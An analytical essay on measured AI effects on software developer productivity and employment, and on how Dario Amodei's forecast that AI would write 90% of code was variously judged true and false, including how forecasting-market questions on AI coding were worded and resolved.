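METR ran the best-known experiment on the question, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each one. Because the developers defined the tasks beforehand, writing more code couldn't make them look more productive.

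Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to shorten them by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted that AI would shorten them by almost 40%.

The tools in that trial, mainly the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are now far out of date. The projects were also unusually hard for AI to help with, since they averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards. So the 19% figure is weak evidence about AI in late 2026. The finding that developers misjudged their own speed will probably hold up longer, and it is a good reason to distrust self-reported speedups.

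METR (2026) tried to update the result with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, starting in August 2025. Ten developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both uncertainty ranges include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them by hand. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most. Developers also found it hard to report their hours when they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size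 of the change.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized business-software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written, up from almost none. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, or 2.09 times. If AI had also been doing 90% of the work, each developer could have produced about ten times as many as before.

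Some of that rise may have had other causes. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The size of the gain is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and some of the researchers' other methods gave much smaller effects. The gain probably didn't come only from splitting work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But the company placed no limits on AI spending and had many new projects, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry. In the company's older repositories, the estimated gain was only 12%, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

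Reviewing became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company coped mainly by checking less by hand. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%, while AI reviewers came to cover 84%. The share of changes that engineers later had to undo didn't rise, but many kinds of damage wouldn't show up in that measure.

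An allowance of 5% for checking may be too low at many other firms. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, describes data from the analytics vendor Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than individual output.

Pull requests are also only a stage on the way to usable software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers in the same week a year earlier. They added up the effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone:

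| What they counted | With all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the packaged versions that developers publish, rose by only 30%. Longer code could explain part of the very large increase in lines of code, but it hardly explains why releases rose less than pull requests.

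Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people have to do something at every stage before the work can move to the next. Fitted to the data on autocomplete, their formula is

gain at the next stage = (0.75 × A^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the gain at the stage before. If *A* is infinite, the gain at the next stage is still only 1.59. Applying the formula five times, from lines to releases, shows that an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by about 9% if people's work at the later stages stayed the same. Autocomplete's actual effect on releases was 10%, so more or faster autocomplete would have achieved almost nothing further.

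Agents did much better at the middle stages than this formula predicts, presumably because they also help with files, commits and pull requests. Kwa's analysis also suggests that extra code can replace other work more easily than the formula allows, at least at Anthropic. So the 9% shows how little automating only the writing of code can achieve, even if AI writes all of it, but it isn't a limit on what agents can do.

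### From the job to the number of engineers

Suppose a speed-up of 1.28 is right, so each piece of software takes 78% of the engineering hours it used to. An employer that wants as much software as before needs 22% fewer engineers. But if software gets cheaper, customers will probably want more of it. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%.

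If the price falls as far as the hours do, customers buy 0.78^(−e) times as much software. Each piece takes 0.78 times the labour, so

labour needed = 0.78 × 0.78^(−e) = 0.78^(1−e)

compared with what employers would have needed without AI. The table also shows the result if AI took over 90% of the whole job, so that only 10% of the hours remained.

| Elasticity *e* | Engineers needed at 78% of the hours | Engineers needed at 10% of the hours |
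|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% fewer | 90% fewer |
| 0.5 | 12% fewer | 68% fewer |
| 1 | No change | No change |
| 2 | 28% more | 10 times as many |

At an elasticity of 0.5, employers would need 90% fewer engineers only if AI made each engineer 100 times as fast. At 1 or above, no speed-up would produce a 90% reduction.

These inputs are illustrative too, and the formula makes strong assumptions: engineers' time is the only cost of software, firms pass on all their savings to customers, wages stay the same, any engineer can do any of the work, and *e* is the same at every price. Ignoring the cost of AI is perhaps the least serious simplification for now. At the company that He and colleagues studied, Claude Code cost $856 per developer in April 2026, which is small compared with a salary.

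Amodei has described both sides of this question. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in May he appealed to the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. Amodei said that if AI does 90% of a job, people do the other 10%, which expands to fill their time and makes them ten times as productive. For the number of jobs not to fall, customers must want at least ten times as much of what these workers produce, so *e* must be at least 1.

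Amodei also said that companies can do the same work with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or do more with the same resources. In the table, those choices correspond to elasticities of 0 and 1. Individual companies have some choice, but that choice depends on whether anyone will pay for the additional software.

The best argument for expecting job losses is that demand takes time to grow. A company can cut its hiring budget within a quarter, while new uses for cheap software may take years to find. The elasticity of demand could therefore be well below 1 at first, even if it eventually rises above 1. Amodei similarly warned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause big disruption. The drop in hiring at firms that adopted Copilot is consistent with this argument.

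There is little evidence on demand. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But total use of each month's new apps didn't rise, and the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. This suggests that demand for more phone apps is limited. It doesn't establish the value of *e*, because many apps were already free and the study excludes software that businesses buy or build for themselves.

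### Anthropic's figures side by side

Anthropic is a useful test of the argument because it has published or stated figures for nearly every step.

| Date | Anthropic's figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | No dismissal of 90% of engineers | Employment |
| February 2026 | Speed-up of perhaps 15–20% | Amodei's estimate of the overall effect |
| March 2026 | Median of 4 times the output | Staff's estimates of their own speed-up |
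| April 2026 | "Well short" of a sustained doubling due to AI | Overall pace of AI progress |
| April–June 2026 | 8 times as much merged code per contributor | Code output |
| May 2026 | More than 80% of merged lines | Code share |
| August 2026 | Claude leads 26% of the work | AI research and development, under supervision |

The February estimate comes from Amodei's conversation with Patel, in which he also said that the model was already writing 90% of the code at Anthropic. He thought coding models were giving "maybe" a 15–20% speed-up, compared with about 5% six months earlier. In September 2025, at about the time of that lower figure, he had put Claude's share of Anthropic's code at "70, 80, 90%". If both rough estimates are right, a code share of at least 70% coincided with a speed-up of about 5%.

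The April statement comes from the system card (the safety and testing report) for the model Claude Mythos Preview. Kwa points out that it doesn't contradict his estimate of researchers becoming 2.5 times as productive, because AI progress also depends on computing power. He uses a formula that Greenblatt has suggested for this:

overall speed-up = (speed-up of people's work)^0.55 × (growth in computing)^0.45

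With computing held constant, overall progress would be only 1.77 times as fast even at Kwa's higher figure of 2.83. Researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for progress to go twice as fast.

Amodei's 15–20% is harder to interpret because he called it a "total factor" speed-up without explaining the term. If he meant overall progress, the same formula implies that people's work had become about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. At the end of 2025, code output per person was still only 2.5 times its old level, which Kwa's method would convert to work being about 1.6 times as fast. On that reading, the two estimates are closer than they look when stated as 15–20% and 2.5 times.

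The staff's own estimate of four times is the least reliable of these figures, because developers in METR's first trial judged their own speed so badly. Anthropic's staff have much better tools than those developers had, and more practice with them, so they could well be right that AI helps them a lot and still be wrong about how much.

Anthropic has kept hiring engineers, and in November 2025 it was still giving applicants its take-home test. But the company is growing fast, so its hiring doesn't show how many engineers it would have hired without AI.

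### Reasoning backwards from headcount

The reverse inference is also a mistake. Companies can still employ plenty of engineers when AI writes most of the code. Amodei complained in September 2025 that people thought his forecast had failed "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers", as Greenblatt quotes him. His objection to that reasoning holds whatever Claude's true share of the code was at the time.

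Firm B has a code share of 90% and hasn't lost any engineers. Firm A could also keep all of its engineers if it needs them for other work or wants more software. In the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests written by AI rose from almost none to about 90%, while the number of people submitting pull requests grew by about half. That number includes some managers who began to write more code, so it isn't a count of engineers, but the company doesn't appear to be replacing its programmers.

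A small speed-up doesn't show that AI writes a small share of the code. An engineer could let AI write every line and spend all the time this saves on explaining what she wants and correcting the result.

A high code share is only weak evidence of widespread task automation, but a low one is stronger evidence against it. Most engineering tasks end in merged code, so if AI writes only 5% of a company's merged lines, it is very unlikely to be completing 90% of the company's engineering tasks by itself. There could be exceptions, for example if the tasks AI completes need only a line or two each.

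### When the argument would hold

The argument gets stronger as AI takes over the rest of the job, because the last few percent raise output the most. When AI does half of an engineer's work without needing supervision, the engineer can produce twice as much. At 90% the engineer can produce ten times as much, and at 99% a hundred times. Going from 90% to 99% therefore cuts the human work per piece of software by a factor of ten, the same as going from zero to 90%.

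Human supervision also has to disappear. In Demirer and colleagues' model, more AI output at one stage produces only limited gains as long as people have to review it or do the later stages. That limit disappears when AI can do every stage and nobody needs to check the result. Agents have already moved partway there, from suggesting lines to submitting whole pull requests. The company in He and colleagues' study went further by letting AI do much of the reviewing, although it is too early to know how much this will lower quality.

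More demand for software would then no longer protect engineers' jobs. The formula for labour assumes that each additional piece of software needs some human hours. If *e* is 2 and each piece takes a thousandth of the old hours, the formula predicts a thousand times as many engineers, because customers would buy a million times as much software. They would surely run out of uses for it long before that. And if AI can produce software without any human hours, additional demand creates no work for engineers.

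Even after AI can do all of today's tasks, engineers could find new work that it can't do, as Amodei expects them to for a while. Employers would need 90% fewer engineers only if AI took over most of that new work too, or if there were little of it. By then, AI would almost certainly be writing close to 100% of the code. But it could be writing 100% years earlier, at companies where engineers still decide what to build and check every change.

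## How one forecast was judged both true and false

The deadline for Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of the code was September 2025. Journalists have mostly said the forecast was wrong, while people at Anthropic have said it was right. They disagree more about what he predicted than about the facts.

### What Amodei said in March 2025

On 10 March 2025, the moderator at the Council on Foreign Relations asked Amodei whether AI would help people do more or leave everyone idle on a basic income. Amodei expected a complicated mix. He worried about jobs but thought comparative advantage would help, because people can stay useful by concentrating on what machines do relatively badly.

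In the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, Amodei used programming as his example. He introduced the forecast with "what we are finding" and said of a world where AI writes 90% of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that "in twelve months, we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. The programmer, he said, would still have to specify what the app should do, make the overall design decisions, fit the new code to other people's code and judge whether the design was secure. As long as people had to supply these parts, he expected AI to make them more productive. He also expected AI systems to take over "all those little islands" eventually, but gave no date.

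The deadline for the 90% was 10 September 2025 at the latest, and the deadline for "essentially all" was 10 March 2026. Amodei said he expected the first ("I think we'll be there") but called the second only possible ("We may be"), so strictly speaking no outcome could have proved the twelve-month part wrong. He gave a probability of 70 or 80% that evening, but it was for a different forecast, about models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners within two to four years.

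The phrase "what we are finding" could mean that Anthropic's engineers were noticing this in their own work, which would suggest he was talking about Anthropic's code. It could also just mean "what we are learning", in which case it doesn't indicate whose code he meant.

### The first verdicts

In early September, two reporters at The Information reviewed the forecast in a column headlined "Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out". They took it to be about "all code". They also asked Claude, which gave Amodei an F and estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code, but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys isn't strong evidence. The column also says that more than six months had passed, but it seems to have come out a few days before the six months were over, since it discusses that week's court ruling on Google.

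Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the startup Julius AI, told the reporters he wouldn't have been surprised if AI had written or first drafted 90% of front-end code, which controls what users see and click on. He thought the share was much lower for back-end code, which runs behind the scenes.

ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* also concluded that the forecast hadn't come true across the industry. ITPro admitted that measuring the share would be extremely hard and relied mainly on Google's figure of around 25%, which was almost a year old by then, and Microsoft's of around 30%. It described the forecast as one about 90% of the code "previously churned out by software developers", which Amodei hadn't said. This wording excludes extra code that nobody would have written without AI, which makes the forecast much harder to fulfil.

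Another critic, in a forum post titled *Dario Amodei*, rated the forecast "False in the relevant sense" and rejected the number of lines as a measure because a simple script could produce huge numbers of them. Someone replied that lines are a poor measure of productivity but a natural measure of the amount of code, and that Amodei had probably meant them. The reply seems right. The worry about scripts is a good reason to exclude machine-made filler from the count, but it doesn't show that Amodei was predicting something other than an amount of code.

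### "Absolutely true", then "on many teams"

Amodei first defended himself in September 2025, when he complained that people were judging the forecast by whether Anthropic had fired its engineers. But The Information and ITPro had based their verdicts on code. He also said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code, and Greenblatt points out that 70% is very different from 90%. If the share was 70%, the forecast had failed even at Anthropic.

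Amodei was more definite in October, in a conversation with Benioff that Greenblatt quotes. He said that some people thought the prediction was wrong, but that "within Anthropic and within a number of companies that we work with" it was "absolutely true". When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied, "On many teams, not uniformly."

Many teams can reach 90% while the company as a whole is far below that. If 40% of a company's merged lines come from teams where AI writes 90%, and the rest from teams where it writes 25%, the company's share is 51%. Amodei's correction in response to Benioff's question was therefore important, but it was not widely repeated. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* changed "many teams" to "most teams" in the text and left teams out of the headline.

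The same article reports Amodei as saying that teams had become roughly ten times as productive. This is hard to reconcile with the 15–20% speed-up he gave Patel four months later. The article may have reported an illustration as fact, since he also gets tenfold productivity in his hypothetical case of AI doing 90% of a job.

### Greenblatt's audit

In October 2025, Greenblatt tried to settle the question in a post for Redwood Research. He read the forecast charitably, as being about Anthropic alone. He also counted code that people wouldn't otherwise have written, as long as it was the kind they might write. He still concluded that the forecast had probably failed, because AI wrote only about half of Anthropic's merged lines, even if its share of all useful code was nearer 90%. Some teams had reached 90% of merged lines, but he thought they were a minority.

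Greenblatt based his estimates on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees, not on a count of code, so outsiders can't check them. Employees also contradicted one another. One said at The Curve, a conference, that AI wrote 90% of the company's code, which Greenblatt considers plainly false. But later figures support him. In January 2026 a spokesperson put the company-wide share at 70% to 90%, and Anthropic's official figure for May 2026 was more than 80% of merged lines. The share was rising quickly, so it very likely hadn't reached 90% by September 2025.

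He then worked out how much the miss should cost Amodei. If "three to six months" meant that Amodei's median was about 4.5 months, he would have thought it perhaps 65% likely that AI would reach 90% within six months. He would then have given a 35% chance to what actually happened. Greenblatt says that he had expected the forecast to fail, and that he would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei. One can calculate this as

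bits won = log₂(Greenblatt's probability for what happened ÷ Amodei's probability for it)

One bit means that one forecaster gave the actual outcome twice the probability the other did. Greenblatt doesn't state his own probability, but 75% would fit, since 0.75 ÷ 0.35 is about 2.1, or 1.1 bits. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Greenblatt about twice as much. A single toss landing heads is about equally strong evidence that a coin has two heads. This difference is a reason to lower one's opinion of Amodei's forecasts a little, but not to dismiss him as a forecaster.

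The score depends on how confident Amodei was. If he gave the forecast a 35% chance of failing, a rival who was certain it would fail would have won only 1.5 bits. But many listeners would have taken six months as the latest it would happen. If Amodei had been 90% sure of meeting that deadline, Greenblatt, who gave failure a 75% chance, would have won 2.9 bits. Greenblatt also hadn't written down his own probability beforehand, so he was partly reconstructing both his and Amodei's.

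Greenblatt was less bothered by the miss than by Amodei's failure to admit it. Anthropic's case for being trusted with dangerous technology depends partly on being honest with the public about what AI can do, and Greenblatt feared that its leaders would be just as slow to admit a mistake if their forecast of extremely powerful AI by early 2027 failed. He recommended putting little trust in Amodei's offhand statements and asked Anthropic to publish a precise figure in an official document and explain how it had measured that figure.

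Greenblatt expected AI to reach 90% at Anthropic after 9 to 15 months rather than six, so between December 2025 and June 2026. It isn't clear whether he was right either, because the May 2026 figure of "more than 80%" is cautious and the true share may or may not have reached 90% by then.

### "Effectively 100%"

Early in 2026, people at Anthropic began to give higher numbers. Cherny said that Claude wrote all of his code and "pretty much 100%" of the code across the company. The spokesperson gave the range of 70% to 90% in reply to Nolan (2026), who reported it in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*. The figure for the Claude Code product was about 90%.

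A few days later, Anthropic's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, said at a Cisco event, "Dario predicted 90%… and today it's effectively 100%," according to The Indian Express' *‘Claude writing Claude’*. He added that Claude was writing Anthropic's products entirely, and that his colleagues, especially on the experimental labs team, regularly submitted pull requests of two to three thousand lines.

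Cherny may well be right about himself, but the claims about the whole company are weaker evidence than the spokesperson's range. The spokesperson gave that range in answer to a direct question about the company-wide figure, and it was less flattering to Anthropic. Cherny and Krieger may have been generalising from the teams they know best, which build the coding tools and use them most. Neither claim can show that the 90% forecast came true, because both describe the situation about five months after its deadline. They do bear on the twelve-month part, and if Krieger had been right about all of Anthropic's code, even that part would have come true there a month early.

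Amodei himself retold the forecast in February, in the conversation with Patel where he also set out his five steps from code share to falling demand for engineers. He now said that he had predicted 90% of the "lines of code", and that this had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many companies that use its models. He dated the forecast to "about eight or nine months ago", but he had made it eleven months earlier. This was probably a slip of memory, but anyone who relied on his retelling would have checked the forecast in November or December 2025 instead of September.

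John Gruber had put the forecast in his calendar, expecting to laugh at it a year later. But in *Claim Chowder* (2026), published on his blog Daring Fireball on 13 March, he thought that AI might well be writing 90% or more of all new lines of code, and that Amodei had been wrong only in being "too facile". Gruber's explanation was that people might be writing about as much code as they had a year earlier, while AI wrote perhaps ten times that amount in apps and libraries that wouldn't otherwise exist.

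Gruber offers no data, and the available estimates for public code are far below 90%, although they miss a lot. His argument still shows how much ITPro's wording matters. He describes something like the invented Firm B, where people write as much code as before and AI adds the rest. Amodei's forecast, as he worded it, would come true there. On ITPro's wording, the figure would be 0%, because AI would have taken over none of the code that developers previously wrote.

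### The readings side by side

| Population | Code counted | Deadline | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All software makers | 90% of merged lines | September 2025 | False | Strong: no estimate came close, and even Anthropic was probably near 50% |
| All software makers | 90% of everything generated | September 2025 | Unknown | None: nobody counts the code that people throw away |
| Anthropic | 90% of merged lines | September 2025 | Very probably false | Fairly strong: Greenblatt's estimate and the company's lower figures in 2026 |
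| Anthropic | 90% of all useful code | September 2025 | Possibly true | Weak: Greenblatt's rough estimate |
| Some Anthropic teams | 90% of merged lines | September 2025 | Probably true | Moderate: Amodei and Greenblatt agreed on this in October |
| Anthropic | Essentially all merged lines | March 2026 | Probably false, ignoring the "may" | Moderate: the spokesperson's range in January and the official figure for May |
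| All software makers | Essentially all lines written | March 2026 | Unknown | Very weak: Gruber's impression |

The forecast came true only if it is limited to certain teams or if "code" is taken very broadly, and Amodei specified neither in March 2025. Someone who heard him say "the code" would most likely have thought of the code that goes into real software, either at Anthropic or everywhere, and in both of those senses the forecast did not come true by the date he gave. It was still much closer to the truth than many people expected, at least for Anthropic.

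People still publish opposite verdicts on the forecast. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed "AI writes 90% of code" as missed in September 2026. HNGN, in an article that first appeared in IBTimes UK, called the forecast accurate for Anthropic but not for the wider industry, where it put the share at 25% to 40%. HNGN also changed the forecast to "up to 90 per cent" by the end of 2025. Adding "up to" makes the forecast almost impossible to fail, because a share of 25% would also satisfy it.

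### How each side could claim to be right

Amodei's defence relies mostly on narrowing whose code the forecast covers. In March he talked about "the code" without any limit, in October about Anthropic and some of its customers, and a moment later about many of Anthropic's teams. A claim about "a number of companies" is especially easy to defend because he could choose the companies after seeing their results.

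The philosopher Nicholas Shackel described a similar pattern in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005) and named it after the motte-and-bailey castle. People in such a castle lived in the bailey, which was pleasant but hard to defend, and retreated under attack to the motte, a mound with a cramped tower on top. Supporters of a motte-and-bailey doctrine make a bold claim. When someone challenges it, they defend a modest claim that sounds much the same, then return to the bold one. One of Shackel's examples is the sociologist David Bloor's definition of knowledge as whatever people take to be knowledge. The definition is easy to defend as a statement about how sociologists use the word, but the bold version is that science is no better than any other set of accepted beliefs.

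In Amodei's case, the bailey (the bolder claim) would be that AI writes 90% of the code, and the motte (the claim that is easier to defend) would be that it does so on many teams at Anthropic. He retreated to the narrower claim when Benioff questioned him, but by February he was again saying that it had "happened at Anthropic", with no mention of teams. The comparison fits only partly, because AI's share of the code at Anthropic was much higher in February than in October, so the bolder claim was closer to the truth when he repeated it. There is also no sign that he planned this. He could easily have had a vague idea of the number and rounded it up.

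Amodei's critics also have a motte and bailey. They can easily defend the claim that AI didn't write 90% of the world's code by September 2025. Their bolder claim is that Amodei predicted the end of programming and that it didn't happen. Using the first claim to support the second treats a forecast about code as a forecast about jobs. In the same answer, Amodei had said that programmers would still be needed and would become more productive.

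For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 people who commented on politics and economics for a living, and studied how they reacted when their predictions failed. They seldom changed their minds as much as they should have. They argued that they were only wrong about the timing, that the predicted event had almost happened, that an unforeseeable shock had intervened, or that they had made the right mistake. Tetlock accepted that such excuses are sometimes correct, but he was suspicious because experts used them far more often after failures than after successes, when they could equally have admitted that they had almost been wrong.

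Amodei says that his forecast came true. He hasn't argued that it was wrong only about the timing, although that is the best defence available to him, at least as far as Anthropic is concerned. That defence would concede the surprising part of the forecast, because plenty of people in March 2025 would have agreed that AI would write 90% of the code someday. Unlike Amodei, Tetlock's experts could rarely dispute whether a forecast had missed and had to explain why it had, because Tetlock had made them predict outcomes that were clear enough for both sides to recognise.

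### Does loose talk deserve a charitable reading?

Amodei was answering a question about jobs without notes, and he can't have expected anyone to check each word a year later. If people hold executives to the exact wording of every interview, executives will stop making checkable forecasts, and the public will learn less about what they expect. Greenblatt worried that his own post would contribute to this, and he explicitly said he was glad Amodei had made predictions.

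This is a good argument for choosing the reading that Amodei most likely had in mind, but not for choosing whichever reading turned out to be true. An easy test is whether someone would have chosen the same reading on 10 March 2025. Many people might have chosen "code at Anthropic", because Amodei said "what we are finding". Hardly anyone would have chosen "code on some teams at Anthropic" or "all code including scripts that people run once".

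It isn't clear that he meant only code at Anthropic. In the same answer he said that AI would eventually do everything people can do "in every industry", so he was thinking well beyond his own company. If he had meant only Anthropic, it would have been natural to tell Benioff that his critics had misunderstood which code he was talking about. Instead, he said the prediction was true within Anthropic and some other companies, which sounds more like pointing to the places where a general forecast had come true.

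The choice matters less than the argument over it suggests, since the forecast very probably failed for Anthropic's merged code as well. The original remark also deserves more charity than the later defence, because Amodei was guessing about the future in March, whereas in October he was making a claim about his own company that he could have checked.

### The forecast of January 2026

Amodei's Davos forecast of 20 January 2026, about a model doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do end to end, has also begun to be judged both true and false. His full wording was more hesitant than most quotations of it: "I think, I don't know, we might be six to 12 months away". According to the World Economic Forum transcript, he also said a few sentences later that there was "a lot of uncertainty" about how fast AI would speed up its own development.

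The retellings made this broader and more certain. Small reported "most, maybe all" correctly, but under a headline about AI replacing software engineers. The Indian Express wrote that Amodei had warned that the profession could become obsolete within 12 months. HNGN stated that he "did not frame his remarks as speculation", although his sentence contains "I think", "I don't know", "might" and "maybe". Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, told people to pay attention to Amodei because "he has the best coding tool in the world", and advised programmers to consider other ways of making a living. Nolan stayed closest to the original, describing a forecast about AI handling most or all software engineering work.

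The forecast's window of six to twelve months from that date runs from 20 July 2026 to 20 January 2027, so it is still open in early October 2026. The strong version, in which AI does all of an engineer's work without help at ordinary companies, looks very unlikely to come true by January. Even at Anthropic, Claude led only 26% of AI research and development in August, with people supervising. A weaker version could come true at a few AI companies, if "most" means just over half of the tasks and engineers are still allowed to direct and check the work. Cherny already talks as if something like this has happened. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that he described Claude Code as fully writing and reviewing code.

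People could disagree about this forecast for the same reasons as before, because Amodei again left most of its terms undefined. He also gave a second date in his February conversation with Patel, when he expected end-to-end coding in "one or two years", which means between February 2027 and February 2028. Even the earliest of those dates falls after the end of the period he gave at Davos, so if he was talking about the same thing both times, he had pushed the forecast back within a month.

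## Forecast questions whose wording failed

People argued afterwards about what Amodei had meant. Forecasting websites try to prevent such arguments by publishing *resolution criteria*, the written rules for judging a forecast true or false, before anyone makes a prediction. Two of these sites, Metaculus and Manifold, host many questions about AI and programming. On Metaculus, people enter probabilities, and staff decide how each question turned out. On Manifold, people buy YES or NO shares with play money, so the price works as a probability, and the question's author usually decides the result.

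Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a contract. If two people read them carefully and reach different but reasonable interpretations, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own. The combined forecast also becomes hard to interpret, because it mixes answers to two questions.

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a check they call Phil Tetlock's Clairvoyance Test. A question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitively whether its criteria had been met. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" fails because countries now rarely declare war, so a clairvoyant who could see every future battle would still have to ask what counts as a war. Amodei's forecast that AI would be writing 90% of the code also fails. A clairvoyant could see who or what would write every line in September 2025, but would have to ask whose code he meant and whether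 throwaway scripts counted.

### An entry-level coder by 2026

Manifold's *Will there be entry-level AI coders by 2026?* was about task automation. To count, an AI had to take a described task through the same steps as someone "just out of undergrad": edit a separate copy of the code, write tests, submit pull requests, and go back and forth with managers. The criteria listed these steps clearly but did not specify how well the AI had to do them, how often it had to succeed, or how much supervision it could have.

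Traders noticed this early. One pointed out that somebody could probably already build a system that did all of it badly. The question's author, who goes by vluzko, replied that the AI had to do it as well as an entry-level coder. When another trader asked again in March 2025, vluzko answered that existing AIs couldn't replace such coders. Manifold adds AI-written summaries of authors' comments to the criteria, and the summary of this answer excluded models "available at the time of resolution". Taken literally, that made YES impossible, since no other models could have done the work by then. Nobody in the later dispute relied on that wording.

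On 6 January 2026, vluzko resolved the question NO. vluzko wrote that it felt "incredibly close", but that they still didn't find it useful to give Claude Code a junior developer's workload and only check the result. A trader, AdamK, objected that this wasn't the written standard. He thought Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, with the right connections to other tools, could already do what the criteria described about as well as a typical new graduate.

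AdamK was right that the criteria never mentioned usefulness to the author. Many human juniors might fail that test, because explaining a task to a beginner and checking the result can take longer than doing it. But vluzko had asked for the standard of an entry-level coder years before the deadline. Another programmer, Isaac King, reported spending over $200 on a project that Claude couldn't finish, though he said anyone he'd want to hire could do it easily. AdamK doubted that even 80% of recent graduates working as engineers in 2019 could have finished it in 80 hours. King was thinking of the juniors he would hire and AdamK of the typical junior, so even a clairvoyant couldn't have resolved the question without asking which kind of junior applied.

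vluzko also argued that the market price supported NO, but traders profit by predicting how the author will decide, so the price partly reflected their guesses about vluzko. AdamK cited Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, which all favoured YES. However, *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI judges can be accurate on clear questions and still fail to notice when a question has no proper answer. In that study, AI agents resolved 1,499 questions, and a human expert who checked 100 of the results found only four errors. The expert also thought that three of the 100 questions should have been *annulled*, meaning cancelled without a score. The agents based on Gemini 3 Pro, which made the first judgements, would not have annulled any of the 1,499.

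### Rules that changed after people had bet

Manifold's *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans in coding ability* began as a question about individual coding tasks. It would resolve YES on 1 February 2027 if nobody could name an economically valuable coding task that a person could do and AI couldn't. This standard was extremely strict, because one obscure task would be enough for NO.

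A trader then remarked that being superhuman at coding involves more than doing well at individual tasks. The author agreed, and on 12 April 2025 the criteria changed to require an AI agent that could replace "any human developer 100% in all their technical work", including designing and monitoring systems but excluding AI research. The trader thought the change was right, but that it departed from what the original criteria had implied.

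The author made the change because *AI 2027* compares its agents with professional developers. That is a fair reading of the scenario's spirit, although its forecasters defined their superhuman coder by coding tasks. The change still moved the question from outperformance to something much closer to job replacement, while the title kept the phrase "coding ability". Accrue's *Markets by Richard Branman*, a page that lists one author's Manifold questions by title, showed this one at 8% in June 2026. A reader who saw only that list would have taken 8% as the chance that AI surpasses everyone at coding, although traders were supposed to estimate the chance that it could do developers' whole technical jobs.

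Metaculus strongly discourages changing a question once it is open, since this can alter the meaning of forecasts people have already made. But detailed criteria can make later changes more likely, because each condition can raise new questions. One example is Manifold's *On Dec 31, 2025, will a widely available AI model be able*, a question about AI writing a complex 2,000-line program. The author set a price limit for access to the model, a maximum length for the instructions and seven technical requirements for the program. Traders still had to ask whether someone could refine the instructions over many attempts, then submit only the final version. The author ruled this out and said they would use their own judgement to detect it.

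One of the clarifications contradicted the requirement it was supposed to clarify. When the author raised the limit on the instructions to 3,000 words, they also wrote that the program needed at least 500 lines, but the minimum was still 2,000 lines in the title and the main list of requirements. A correct 1,000-line program would have met only the new minimum.

### What a company reports

Branman, the author on Accrue's list, also asked whether "a major tech company, besides Anthropic" would report before 1 April 2026 that AI generated at least 98% of its code. The question had closed at 4% when Accrue listed it. The answer depended on what companies reported rather than on their actual code share, so it could be YES because of a mistaken report, or NO even if a company had reached 98% without announcing it.

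In his audit of Anthropic, posted by Redwood Research, Greenblatt disputed the 90% figure for the whole company, even though he thought it was a reasonable summary of what Amodei had told Benioff. A question about whether Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had reported 90% could therefore have resolved YES while a question about the true share resolved NO.

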